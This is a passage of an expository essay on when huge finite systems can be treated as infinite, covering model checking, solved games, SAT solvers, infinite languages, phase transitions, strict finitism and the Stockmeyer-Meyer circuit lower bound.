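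The order of the bits can greatly change the size of the diagram. One function of 300 bits, grouped into 150 pairs, is 1 when both bits of at least one pair are 1. If the two bits of each pair are next to each other in the order, the diagram has 302 nodes, counting the boxes. If the first bits of all the pairs come before all the second bits, it has 2^151 nodes, or about 3 × 10^45. Bryant explains the difference by imagining someone who reads the bits in order. In the first case, the reader needs to remember only whether a complete pair has turned up and perhaps the previous bit. In the second, the reader has to remember all of the first 150 bits, so the diagram needs a separate branch for each possible combination.

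Bryant proved in 1986 that, whatever the variable order, at least one bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) nodes. Bryant (1991), in *On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions*, proved exponential growth for specific bits of the product, including the middle one. These bounds are weak at practical sizes, since 2^(n/8) is only 256 when n is 64. Bollig's survey *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams* reports a stronger bound by Woelfel, which implies that 64-bit multiplication needs more than 70 million nodes and 128-bit multiplication more than 3 × 10^17.

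A table for 64-bit multiplication has 2^128 rows, far fewer than the table for the parity of 300 bits, but the diagram for multiplication is much larger. The lower bound also applies only to diagrams. Small circuits can multiply numbers, and people can verify multipliers by other means. In 1998 David Russinoff published a machine-checked proof that the floating-point multiplication algorithm of AMD's K7 processor meets the industry standard. He reasoned about numbers algebraically, so he did not need a diagram of every bit.

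### Verifying states in bulk

A decision diagram can also represent a set of states, by giving 1 for the states in the set and 0 for all others. Burch, Clarke and colleagues built a verification method on this idea in *Symbolic model checking* (1990) and described it in full in their 1992 article of the same name. Model checking automatically determines whether a finite system meets a written specification. Earlier model checkers listed the states one by one, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components.

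The symbolic method begins with a diagram of the system's transition rule, a function of two states that is 1 when the first can lead to the second. A second diagram represents the set of starting states. The program combines the two to find every state that the system can reach in one step, adds these states to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. Each round can add an astronomical number of states. The program then checks whether the set contains any state that the specification forbids.

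Burch and colleagues tried the method on simple processor pipelines. These read two registers, combine their contents and write the result to a register, with up to three instructions in progress at once. The specification required the destination register to receive the right result after the right delay. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. For an 8-bit version, the diagram representing the transition rule had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

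The diagrams grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register, because a fixed number of signals passes from one bit position to the next. Burch and colleagues warned that adding a multiply instruction would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable. Other researchers later refined the method and handled more than 10^120 states, which is Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations in the history of the universe.

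Even with small diagrams, the search is impractical if it takes too many rounds. For the 300-bit counter that goes up by one, each round adds a single state, so the basic method would need about 2^300 rounds. Burch and colleagues describe iterative squaring, which first finds the pairs of states one step apart, then those up to two steps apart, then up to four, and so on. For the counter, 300 doublings cover the whole run, and the diagrams stay small because comparing two numbers bit by bit requires storing very little information. For many other systems, Burch and colleagues found that iterative squaring made the diagrams impractically large.

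A proof about a finite system sometimes doesn't require listing its reachable states. For example, a 300-bit machine might start with every bit at 0 and flip exactly two bits at each step, choosing them by some complicated rule. Predicting its state after 10^50 steps may be impossible in practice. But flipping two bits at a time keeps the number of 1s even, so whatever the rule, the machine can never reach a state with exactly one bit set to 1.

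Such arguments do not depend on the system being finite. *Model Checking*, by Clarke and Lerda, describes how researchers extended the method to software and to some properties of systems with unbounded state spaces. Programmers have also verified substantial software by writing proofs that a computer checks. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. They proved that the code meets its specification, assuming the compiler and hardware work correctly.

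### Solved games

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) announced a proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program searched about 10^14 positions forward from the start, or one in every five million.

The program used *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose Black already has a move that secures a draw and is considering another. If White has a reply that holds Black to a draw or worse, the program can reject the second move without examining White's other replies. With b possible moves at each turn, a full search d turns deep visits about b^d positions. Pruning can reduce this to about b^(d/2) if the program searches the best moves first.

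Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that, even under very optimistic assumptions, pruning alone would have left about 10^21 positions to search, more than a lifetime's work. So they also worked backwards from the end of the game and computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces come off the board quickly and the forward search soon reaches a position with a known result. They had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

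Othello is much larger, with about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reported that perfect play on the standard 8 × 8 board also leads to a draw. He first estimated the value of all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same. He then chose 2,587 that would settle the game if his estimates were right. To prove those estimates, he solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares using a modified version of the Othello program Edax. The search covered about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or one for every six or seven billion in the game.

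Edax's predictions helped make this proof feasible. Pruning works best when the program searches the strongest moves first, and Edax is good at predicting which those are. A wrong prediction makes the search longer but cannot produce a wrong result.

The Othello result is still a claim. In November 2023 the blog Computational Complexity (2023) noted that nobody had independently verified or refereed it. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, then examined the modified code and said in the forum discussion *Othello is solved (weakly)* (Delorme, 2023) that he approved of the changes. His review is useful evidence about the software, but it is not a repeat of the computation. Takizawa has published his code and data so that others can check them, and he argues that an undetected hardware error would be very unlikely to change the result.

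Both results are also *weak* solutions. They establish the outcome from the starting position and a way to achieve it, but leave the value of most other positions unknown. Takizawa's program will never lose, but he does not guarantee that it will exploit an opponent's blunder. A *strong* solution covers every position that can arise. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that storing one for checkers would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression, which was impractical. Whether checkers counts as knowable therefore depends on the question. Anyone can now find out how the game ends with perfect play, but the complete table is still far too large to store.

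### Satisfiability solvers

The *satisfiability problem* asks whether each variable in a logical formula can be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. It is *NP-complete*, which means its solutions are quick to check and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Yet engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Many of these formulas come from checking chips and software.

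A modern solver makes a provisional choice for one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a condition that forbids that combination. Suppose a formula with 300 variables requires that if A is true, B must be both true and false. When the solver tries making A true, it finds a contradiction and records that A is false, which eliminates 2^299 assignments.

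Solvers have also settled problems in pure mathematics. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. There are 2^7825, or about 10^2355, ways to colour the larger set. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes that other programs can check.

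By contrast, a person can settle Aaronson's pigeonhole formulas by counting, but standard solvers fail on them at sizes far smaller than that of the colouring problem. The formula for 30 pigeons and 29 holes has only 870 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, yet a standard solver will not finish in any reasonable time.

### Are these selected successes?

Defenders of the inference reply that these are the cases that worked. Burch and colleagues claimed only that their method performs well on some useful systems, without improving the worst case, and they left open which systems those are. The explosion in the number of states still limits model checking on large industrial designs. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, and it remains unsolved.

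Many of the successful examples also had designs that made them easier to analyze. Engineers build pipelines from regular, repeated parts, and the seL4 team designed its kernel with a proof in mind. Such regularity is probably rare, since Shannon's counting argument shows that almost no function of 300 bits has a small diagram.

However, these functions need about 7 × 10^87 gates, and nobody could build a device that large. Any machine we can build has a description much shorter than its table of states, so the functions in Shannon's argument are not typical of real machines. But a short description does not guarantee an easy answer. The machine that searches for a factor of a 400-digit number is simple to describe, yet nobody knows a feasible way to find where it stops.

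The disputed inference goes from a large number of cases to the conclusion that no method takes much less work than checking them all. A single counterexample shows that this inference is invalid, however people found it. Parity is a counterexample with 2^300 cases, and the colouring problem is one with 2^7825 that nobody designed to be easy. Selection matters more for claims about other systems. A few successes are no evidence that the next system will be equally tractable, and anyone who claims that every finite system is knowable in practice needs much more than a list of solved games.

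When a system is tractable because its designers made it so, designers of other systems can often do the same. They can limit how much information passes between components, or leave out features they cannot verify, and accept a slower or less convenient system. Engineers may then be able to prove far more about one controller than about another with the same number of states. If nobody designed a system this way, its large number of states still does not show that verification is impossible, but its owners have no particular reason to expect a proof.

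## Infinity as a useful simplification

A builder who treats the ground as flat in effect assumes that the Earth's radius is infinite. The assumption is harmless over 100 metres, where the ground curves away from a level line by less than a millimetre. Over 100 kilometres it curves away by almost 800 metres, and anyone planning a radio link across that distance has to allow for it. Builders make the assumption because it simplifies their work, not because the Earth's curvature is unknowable, and they drop it when the error matters.

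Linguists, physicists and computer scientists often treat large finite systems as infinite as a simplification. This works as long as the conclusions they draw from it hold for the real system. They do not need to say whether anyone could check all the cases or whether a shortcut exists.

### Shorter descriptions of finite languages

Human language is finite in several respects. Savitch (1991), in *Infinity is in the Eye of the Beholder*, notes that a sentence must fit into a speaker's memory, and that people without pencil and paper lose track of some nested structures more than about five levels deep. Linguists still usually describe a language as an infinite set of sentences. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that they do so to keep the description simple.

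Savitch formalized this idea in *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite* (1993). He defines a language as any set of finite strings of symbols. He calls a finite language *essentially infinite* if some infinite language agrees with it on every string up to a certain length and has a smaller description. Without the agreement requirement, the set of all possible strings could serve as the infinite language, since it is very easy to describe and contains every finite language, even though it also contains the strings that the finite language excludes.

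One of his examples is the parity problem. A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", are enough to recognise strings of any length with an odd number of 1s. If the strings may have at most 300 symbols, the automaton also has to count symbols, which takes at least 301 states. With fewer, it would return to an earlier state while reading some acceptable string of 300 symbols. It would then also accept that string with the symbols between the two visits repeated any number of times, so there would be no limit on the length of the strings it accepts.

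The same thing happens with strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The two grammar rules S → ab and S → aSb generate all of them. If the number of a's is capped at N, a finite automaton needs 2N + 1 states, one for each number of a's read so far and one for each number of b's still to come. For N = 1,024, it needs 2,049 states.

This comparison greatly exaggerates how much the cap lengthens the description, because it also changes the type of description. No finite automaton can recognise the uncapped language. The two rules form a *context-free grammar*, which is a more powerful type, and another such grammar can enforce the cap of 1,024 with about forty rules. It starts from one a and one b and goes through ten stages, each of which adds either nothing or a fixed power of two of both letters. Within the same type of description, the cap therefore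 increases the length from two rules to about forty.

Savitch proved that examples of this kind exist for almost any type of grammar. He assumes only that there are finitely many grammars of each size and that at least one grammar, G, generates an infinite language. Cutting that language off at length 1, 2, 3 and so on produces infinitely many different finite languages. Only finitely many grammars are no larger than G, and each generates a single language, so all but finitely many of the cut-off languages need a grammar larger than G.

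Treating other languages as infinite doesn't simplify their description. One example is the language of strings made up of a sequence of 0s and 1s, the letter c, and the same sequence again. If the sequence can have up to 20 symbols, an automaton needs more than four million states to handle these strings correctly, even if its results on longer strings don't matter, because it must distinguish every possible first half. If the second half is instead the first half written backwards, treating the language as infinite still doesn't simplify the automaton, but it does simplify a context-free grammar once the length limit is high enough. Savitch concludes that whether a language is essentially infinite depends less on the language than on how people choose to describe it. A shorter description is a good reason to use an infinite model, but it isn't evidence that the language has infinitely many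 sentences.

The mathematical linguist Andras Kornai goes further in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* (2014), arguing that for purposes of communication there is no line, sharp or fuzzy, between finite and infinite languages. In his example, a speaker tosses a coin repeatedly, saying "great-" after each heads and ending the sentence with "grandfather was a true pioneer" at the first tails. This grammar has two states and no longest sentence, but its sentences average only six words. Limiting it to nine greats would keep 99.9% of the sentences but require at least ten states.

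The limit barely affects how much the speaker can communicate. By Shannon's measure, which counts rarer messages as more informative, the unlimited language carries 2 bits per sentence on average and the limited one about 1.98. Reporting the roll of a fair die takes only six possible sentences, but each carries 2.585 bits, so a language with six sentences can carry more information per sentence than one with infinitely many. Kornai also points out that a limit sometimes simplifies a grammar. English speakers can stack adjectives, as in "big white dog", but they can't say "every some dog", and a rule that let quantifiers repeat would need an exception to prevent this.

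Kornai's argument depends on his choice to measure the average information per sentence, which changes very little when someone removes the rare long sentences. But removing them also gives an infinite language a longest sentence, so the distinction between finite and infinite languages is still sharp on that property.

### The laptop as a Turing machine

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 137 billion bits, so its memory alone can be in 2^137,000,000,000 states. Strictly, the laptop is a finite automaton. Kornai (2025), in *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, notes that adding n bits of memory multiplies the number of states by 2^n. Treated as a finite automaton, a laptop with an added memory module is therefore a vastly different machine, although every program runs as before.

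Computer scientists avoid this by modelling the laptop as a Turing machine, which separates a fixed program from an unlimited tape. The same description then covers the laptop before and after the upgrade. Savitch remarks that the simplest finite model is often an infinite model with a finiteness condition added, which here is that the program does not run out of memory. A programmer who proves that a sorting program works on lists of every length has also proved that it works on the lists that fit, without needing to know the limit.

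The proof applies to the laptop only if the laptop performs the same operations as the model. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported a fault in the binary search he had written for the Java library. To look up a word in an ordered list, the program repeatedly finds the midpoint between two positions by adding them and halving the sum. Textbook proofs of this method are correct for unbounded integers, but Java's standard integers stop at about two billion. On lists of more than about a billion entries, the sum could exceed that limit and come out negative, causing the program to fail.

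Turing's halting theorem also concerns the unbounded model, but it doesn't apply to finite cases the way a proof that a program sorts every list does. The sorting proof covers short lists because it covers all lists. The halting theorem shows that no method decides halting for every program, which leaves open whether a method could do so for programs with limited memory. The success of the Turing machine as a model of laptops therefore gives no support to the strong reading, since people can rely on the model for sorting and still reject it for halting.

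### Boiling with finitely many molecules

At normal pressure, water turns to steam at 100 °C, and its density drops abruptly. Physicists call such a change a *phase transition* and try to derive it from the behaviour of molecules using statistical mechanics. In that theory, the density of a finite collection of molecules cannot change perfectly abruptly.

The reason is easiest to see for a system with finitely many states. Physicists compute its large-scale properties from the *partition function* Z, which adds up one term for each state:

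Z = sum of exp(−E/kT)

where E is the energy of the state, T is the temperature and k is a constant. Every term is positive and changes smoothly with temperature. A sum of finitely many such terms is also positive and smooth, and so is its logarithm, from which physicists obtain the energy and other properties. None of these can jump.

Physicists therefore take the *thermodynamic limit*, in which the number of particles and the volume both grow without bound while the density stays fixed. A limit of smooth functions need not be smooth, so a true jump can appear. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, quotes the physicist Leo Kadanoff's conclusion that phase transitions, strictly speaking, require an infinite system. The theory still describes the water in a kettle very well, even though that water contains finitely many molecules.

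Norton uses a simple family of functions to explain how this is possible:

f_n(x) = (x/L)^(2n)

Each function is smooth. For n = 1, the function rises gently, from 0.98 at one per cent below L to 1.02 at one per cent above. For n = 1,000, it rises from about 2 × 10^-9 to about 4 × 10^8 over the same range. In the limit of infinite n, it is 0 below L and infinite above. For n = 10^23, roughly the number of molecules in a teaspoon of water, it climbs from a thousandth to a thousand within 4 parts in 10^23 of L, which no instrument could distinguish from a jump.

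The approximation gets worse as samples get smaller. Norton quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who wrote that experiments on deliberately small samples show the expected rounding of the transition, so experimenters can measure where the infinite theory begins to fail. Norton adds that establishing that a real transition was perfectly discontinuous would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

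### Norton's ellipsoid

The boiling example involves two uses of infinity. A physicist can compute a property for larger and larger finite systems and see what value it approaches, or can study an imaginary system with infinitely many particles. Norton calls the limiting value an approximation if it describes the real system inexactly. He reserves the word "idealisation" for a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the first. This is narrower than the usual sense, which covers any deliberately false assumption. Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation matters because the infinite system may not have the property that the finite systems approach.

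Sometimes it does. Norton takes a sphere of radius 1 and inserts a cylinder of length a between its two halves, which makes a capsule. The ratio of the capsule's surface area to its volume is

(2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3)

which approaches 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good stand-in for a long capsule.

Next, Norton stretches the sphere in one direction into an ellipsoid with radius 1 at the middle and a distance a from its centre to each tip. Its equation is x²/a² + y² + z² = 1. As a grows, the first term approaches zero at any fixed x, which leaves y² + z² = 1, the equation of the same infinite cylinder. But the ratio of the ellipsoid's area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, rather than the cylinder's 2, because the volume is 4πa/3 and the area approaches π²a.

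The discrepancy comes from the taper. At a fraction u of the way from the centre to a tip, the ellipsoid has radius √(1 − u²), and thinner parts have more surface for their volume. A long ellipsoid is almost indistinguishable from a cylinder near the middle, but half-way to the tip its radius is always 0.87, regardless of its length. Using the cylinder to estimate the surface-to-volume ratio would therefore give an answer 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not reduce the error.

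Taking a limit can also fail to produce an infinite system. As a sphere's radius r grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, approaches 0. But no infinite sphere exists, because a sphere consists of the points at a fixed distance from a centre, and no point is infinitely far away. The value 0 is still a good approximation for a very large sphere.

Infinite physical systems can also break laws that every finite system in the sequence obeys. Norton considers a row of equal masses joined by springs, all at rest. A finite row stays at rest unless something outside disturbs it, but the equations of motion also allow the masses in an infinite row to start moving spontaneously. Each mass moves because the next one along pushes or pulls it, and in an endless row there is always a next one. Determinism and conservation of energy both fail. Physicists rule out such solutions by adding conditions,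 such as a limit on how far any mass may move. Norton concludes that the finite systems take precedence, since physicists correct the infinite system to match them when the two conflict.

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that the infinite system is essential to explanation. Many different fluids behave in the same way near their *critical point*, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears. Physicists explain this with renormalisation, in which they repeatedly group particles into clusters and find that most differences between the fluids fade away. Batterman holds that we need the infinite limit to see which details don't matter, and that a separate, perfectly accurate account of each finite sample would not explain why the samples agree.

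Norton replies that the method works on finite systems. In a space of d dimensions, each round of grouping reduces the number of particles by a factor b^d, which makes sense only if the number is finite. The critical point then marks the value that the finite systems approach. Jeremy Butterfield takes a position between the two. He accepts that the limit displays new behaviour, but his slogan, which Norton reports as "emergence before the limit", means that large finite systems already show that behaviour closely enough.

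Batterman's point about explanation may well be right, since knowing which details are irrelevant is different from knowing all the details. But neither side claims that the water in a kettle has a perfect discontinuity just because the infinite model has one. An idealisation can be indispensable for understanding a finite system even if the system lacks some of the idealisation's properties.

### How large is large enough?

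Saying that a system is large enough to count as infinite raises the question of where the boundary lies. If a machine with 2^300 states is effectively unbounded, then surely one with 2^300 − 1 states is too. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that even a machine with two states is effectively unbounded.

In his 1975 essay "Wang's Paradox", Michael Dummett discussed the argument that every number is small, because zero is small and if n is small then so is n + 1. His target was *strict finitism*, the view that the only numbers that exist are those people can represent in practice. He concluded that words like "small" are incoherent when used in this way, and that strict finitism is incoherent too. Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, describe the choice this argument leaves strict finitists. They can either deny that every number has a successor, which severely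 weakens arithmetic, or accept it and have to explain why their supply of numbers ever ends.

A theorem that Rohit Parikh published in 1971 shows that a person could hold all of these beliefs and never run into trouble. Parikh, in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, begins with the number 67^(257^729), which has about 10^1757 digits, and asks what it means to claim that a numeral for it exists. He then adds a new predicate, "feasible", to ordinary arithmetic, with these axioms:

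- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, then x + 1 is feasible.
- A certain huge number θ is not feasible.

The theory is inconsistent, because applying the second axiom θ times proves that θ is feasible. Mathematical induction would give the same result in one step, so Parikh excludes induction on statements containing the new predicate. According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh proved that if a proof in this theory is short enough compared with θ, and its conclusion does not mention feasibility, then ordinary arithmetic already proves the same conclusion. Assuming that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, no short proof reaches a contradiction. Carbone's *Cycling in proofs and feasibility* (2000) later related Parikh's bound to cycles in the graphs that track formulas through a proof.

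However, θ must be far larger than any number of states discussed so far, because a short proof can show that a very large number is feasible. Call a number x *good* if adding 2^x to any feasible number gives another feasible number. Zero is good, because adding 2^0 adds 1. If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. Three hundred short steps therefore show that 300 is good. Since 0 is feasible, 2^300 is feasible too.

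To repeat the trick, call a number n *very good* if adding 2^n to any good number gives another good number. The same argument then reaches 2^(2^n) in about n steps, and each further repetition adds another level of exponents. Sazonov notes in the mailing-list post *feasibility* that a proof of practical length that uses abbreviations shows that a tower of a thousand 2s is feasible in Parikh's sense.

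So Parikh's theorem doesn't help someone who sets the boundary of feasibility at 2^300, the number of states of the 300-bit machine. If 2^300 is infeasible and every feasible number has a feasible successor, a contradiction follows in a proof of a few hundred lines. Such a person has to give up one of these claims, most naturally the one about successors, and accept that there is a boundary even if nobody can say exactly where it is.

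Crispin Wright replied to Dummett in 1982 that strict finitism survives the paradox, and Ofra Magidor later objected that Dummett had not shown the view to be incoherent. *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism* (2019) finds that some of her objections fail. Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, turns to non-standard models of arithmetic, which contain elements larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, the ordinary numbers include 0 and the successor of each of their members, but not these larger elements. This gives a consistent picture of a vague predicate with no last case, but it relies on elements that no one could reach by counting.

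Gorbow and Linnebo avoid a fixed boundary. On their view, *feasibilism*, a construction is possible in practice if it passes complexity theory's usual test of polynomial growth. Every number has a successor, and no particular number is the last feasible one. They object that strict finitism depends on parochial facts about what kind of creatures we are, but the dispute over large finite systems is largely about such facts. Feasibilism avoids the paradox by using a standard of growth instead, and that standard can't settle those facts for a single machine.

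Kornai prefers explicit limits. In his 2025 talk he suggested, by reasoning he called highly speculative, that an upper bound of 10^40 or less would be enough for the mathematics he needs. He also considered a number of the form 10^r + 1, where r is odd and greater than ten billion. By his estimate, a general primality test would take about 10^66 steps on this number. But 10^r + 1 is divisible by 11 whenever r is odd, so it isn't prime. Kornai accepts this proof even though the number is far above his limit, so limiting the size of numbers doesn't have to limit what people can prove about them.

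An ordinary idealisation doesn't need a sharp boundary. The capsule's ratio differs from 2 by less than 4/(3a), so the error shrinks gradually as the capsule lengthens. Someone who can tolerate a 1% error can use the infinite cylinder once the cylindrical part is about 66 times as long as the radius, and a stricter tolerance requires a longer capsule. The paradox arises only for people who want large systems to differ in kind from small ones, as decidable questions differ from undecidable ones.

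### Computers larger than the universe

In AI safety research, some theorists deliberately ignore limits on computing power and ask how a program would solve a problem if it could run indefinitely. They do this to separate not knowing what to compute from lacking the computing power to do it. Claude Shannon did this for chess in 1950. He described how a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, and calculated that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years for its first move. The procedure was useless in practice, but it showed that the remaining problem was the amount of computation required.

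Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, calls this approach *unbounded analysis*. He thinks a clever civilisation might get about 10^100 computations out of our universe, but not 10^(10^100). He argues that a computer able to perform that many is, in practice, equivalent to a *hypercomputer*, a hypothetical machine that can do what no Turing machine can. Nobody will ever build either, and both let theorists state ideas without accounting for limited resources.

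The equivalence holds only for that purpose. A hypercomputer could solve the halting problem for all programs, which no finite computer can do. Yudkowsky warns that infinite cases have mathematical pitfalls, and says that replacing an infinite computer with a vast finite one can be an improvement.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an idealised agent called AIXI, which considers every program that might be producing its observations. No algorithm can compute its choices. Hutter also defined a version called AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. This version is computable, in roughly t × 2^l steps for each decision, but with l = 300 it is as impractical as a search through the states of the 300-bit machine.

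The other example concerns two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both will find a proof if they search without limit, rather than wait for each other forever. This left open whether the result depended on the unlimited search. Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that suitable programs still cooperate once the limit is high enough. Like the formula 4/(3a) for the capsule, his work showed that the idealisation's conclusion also holds at finite sizes.

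### Tests for an idealisation

These cases suggest that an infinite model of a finite system is reliable only if the property of interest approaches a definite value as the system grows. One of Norton's examples is a square divided like a chessboard into black and white squares, which become smaller at every stage. Half of the area is black at every stage, so the average shade stays the same. The colour at the point one third of the way across and two fifths of the way up goes white, white, black, black, and repeats this pattern forever. The sequence therefore supports a conclusion about the average shade, but not about the colour of that point.

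Convergence does not justify treating a finite system as infinite if the system is too small for the limit to be informative. The logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. Wherever anyone has compared the two directly, the estimate is slightly too high. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the error changes sign infinitely often, so somewhere the estimate becomes too low. Mathematicians expect this to happen first near 1.4 × 10^316. Littlewood's theorem alone gives no way to predict whether the estimate is too high or too low for numbers of twenty digits. Applying a result about infinity to a system of a given size requires a bound on the error at that size or, failing that, measurements like those that physicists make on small samples.

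The conclusion must also hold once the finite limit is restored. Proofs about all lists pass this test if the computer's arithmetic matches the model, but Bloch's binary search failed it. The spontaneous motion of the infinite row of springs also fails, because it doesn't occur in any finite row, however long.

Undecidability fails in the same way as the row of springs. Halting is decidable at every finite memory size, so if the sequence of ever larger machines has a limiting property, it is decidability. The computation needed to decide halting does grow along the sequence, and any comparison between a large finite machine and an infinite one has to be in terms of that computation.

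## When a fixed finite problem can be shown to be out of reach

Inferring from a huge number of cases that a system is effectively unbounded assumes that no other method takes much less computation than checking every case. Proving this for a particular system requires a lower bound on the computation needed at that system's own size, and theorists have very few such bounds. The evidence people offer instead is usually weaker. A theorem may describe how the computation grows but not how much is needed at the size in question, or it may concern the worst case when the case at hand is easier. Often there is no theorem, only an assumption that many people have tried and failed to refute.

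### Chess on larger boards

People who call chess intractable often have in mind a theorem about generalised chess, which is played on an n × n board with a number of pieces that can grow with the board. In a 1981 paper, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in this game is *complete for exponential time*. This means that a computer can solve the problem in exponentially many steps, and that it can quickly translate any other problem solvable in that time into a chess position on a large enough board. Some of those problems provably take exponential time, so generalised chess does too.

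The result depends on the drawing rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein allowed games to last for exponentially many moves. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which limits the length of a game. James Storer studied n × n chess with a limit that grows only polynomially, and found it *complete for polynomial space*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That much memory is enough because the computer can play through one line of moves at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. Most theorists believe that the hardest problems in this class take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it, so the lower bound for chess under this rule is a conjecture.

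Neither theorem applies to the 8 × 8 board. Suppose the rules made White win at once on every board up to 8 × 8 and stayed the same on larger boards. Both theorems would still hold, because they depend only on what happens as the boards grow, but the 8 × 8 game would be trivial. The theorems therefore cannot show that ordinary 8 × 8 chess is hard. The case for calling it out of reach consists of its 10^40 to 10^50 positions and the failure of the methods people have tried.

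### What a time limit leaves of undecidability

A limit on running time makes the halting problem decidable, but part of Turing's argument still applies. According to Stockmeyer and Meyer, Manuel Blum proved in 1966 that any machine that solves the time-limited problem must take about as long as the limit allows on infinitely many inputs.

The proof resembles Turing's. Suppose a fast tester could determine, in at most t/2 steps, whether a program halts within t steps when run on its own text. One could then write a second program that runs the tester on its input, loops forever if the tester outputs "halts in time", and stops at once if it outputs "does not". Suppose this second program is run on its own text. If the tester outputs "halts in time", the program never halts. If the tester outputs "does not", the program halts just after the tester finishes, well before step t. The tester is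 wrong either way, so no such tester exists. A limit of 2^300 steps takes only 301 binary digits to write down, so the number of steps needed to answer the question can grow exponentially with the question's length.

This limits general methods, but it implies little about any one program. The program that defeats the tester contains the tester, so it is longer. A much larger tester could have the answers built in for all programs of up to a million symbols, and the argument would produce no contradiction. The argument also proves only that the tester fails on a program built to defeat it.

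Theorists can prove less when the limit is on memory. They have shown that a general tester can't use much less memory than the programs it tests, but not that it must take a long time. Deciding from a machine's description whether it halts within its memory is PSPACE-complete. For machines like the 300-bit one, every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

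### A proof at one fixed size

In 1967, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht showed that circuits for a version of arithmetic in which every variable has an explicit upper limit must grow exponentially. Stockmeyer and Meyer followed his method, but they wanted a problem that had not been made finite by adding such limits, and they wanted to show that a specific input size requires a specific number of gates.

They chose a logic called the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor. Its sentences are about the whole numbers from 0 upward and finite sets of them. They are built from "x + 1", comparisons such as "x < y", and "x is in S", using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". For example, "for every number there is a larger one" is true, and "some finite set contains every number" is false. J. Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot had found around 1960 that an algorithm can decide whether any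 such sentence is true.

Stockmeyer and Meyer's version of the language has 63 symbols, so six bits are enough to code each one, and a sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits. One can pad shorter sentences with blanks to reach this length. They proved that any circuit that takes these 3,660 bits and correctly outputs whether the sentence is true must contain more than 10^125 gates. By their estimate, the known universe would hold no more protons than this even if protons filled it completely. Stockmeyer included the result in his 1974 thesis, and the two published it in a journal in 2002.

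The proof has four steps.

1. There are 2^(2^430) yes-or-no functions of 430 bits, and fewer circuits than that with 2^420 gates of one standard type. So some function has no circuit of that size.
2. List the functions in a fixed order and let f be the first one that has no such circuit.
3. For every string x of 430 bits, write a sentence of 610 symbols that is true exactly when f(x) = 1.
4. Suppose a small circuit could decide all these sentences. A circuit of fewer than 2 × 10^11 gates can turn x into its sentence. Joining the two would produce a circuit for f that is smaller than any circuit for f can be.

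The hardest part was fitting the sentence into 610 symbols. A finite set can serve as a long string of bits, where bit i is 1 if the number i is in the set, so a single letter can stand for an entire circuit or for every stage of its computation. Stockmeyer and Meyer needed 397 symbols to express that some circuit with 2^420 gates computes a given function, using a trick that replaces several copies of a formula with one. In the finished sentence, 133 symbols spell out a number that encodes x, and the other 477 are the same for every x.

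Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to the Berry paradox, which concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". That phrase seems to name the integer in eighteen syllables. Their proof avoids the paradox because a short sentence can single out f without giving an efficient way to compute it.

According to a comment under the blog post *P=NP* (2017), the same formulas imply that sentences as short as 564 symbols require more gates than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Stockmeyer and Meyer show that 614 symbols still require more than 10^125 gates if circuits may use random bits and need to be right only two thirds of the time. They know that the number of gates also grows exponentially for quantum circuits. They have no figure for a particular length, but expect that one could be proved for sentences of a few thousand symbols.

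### Which sentences are hard?

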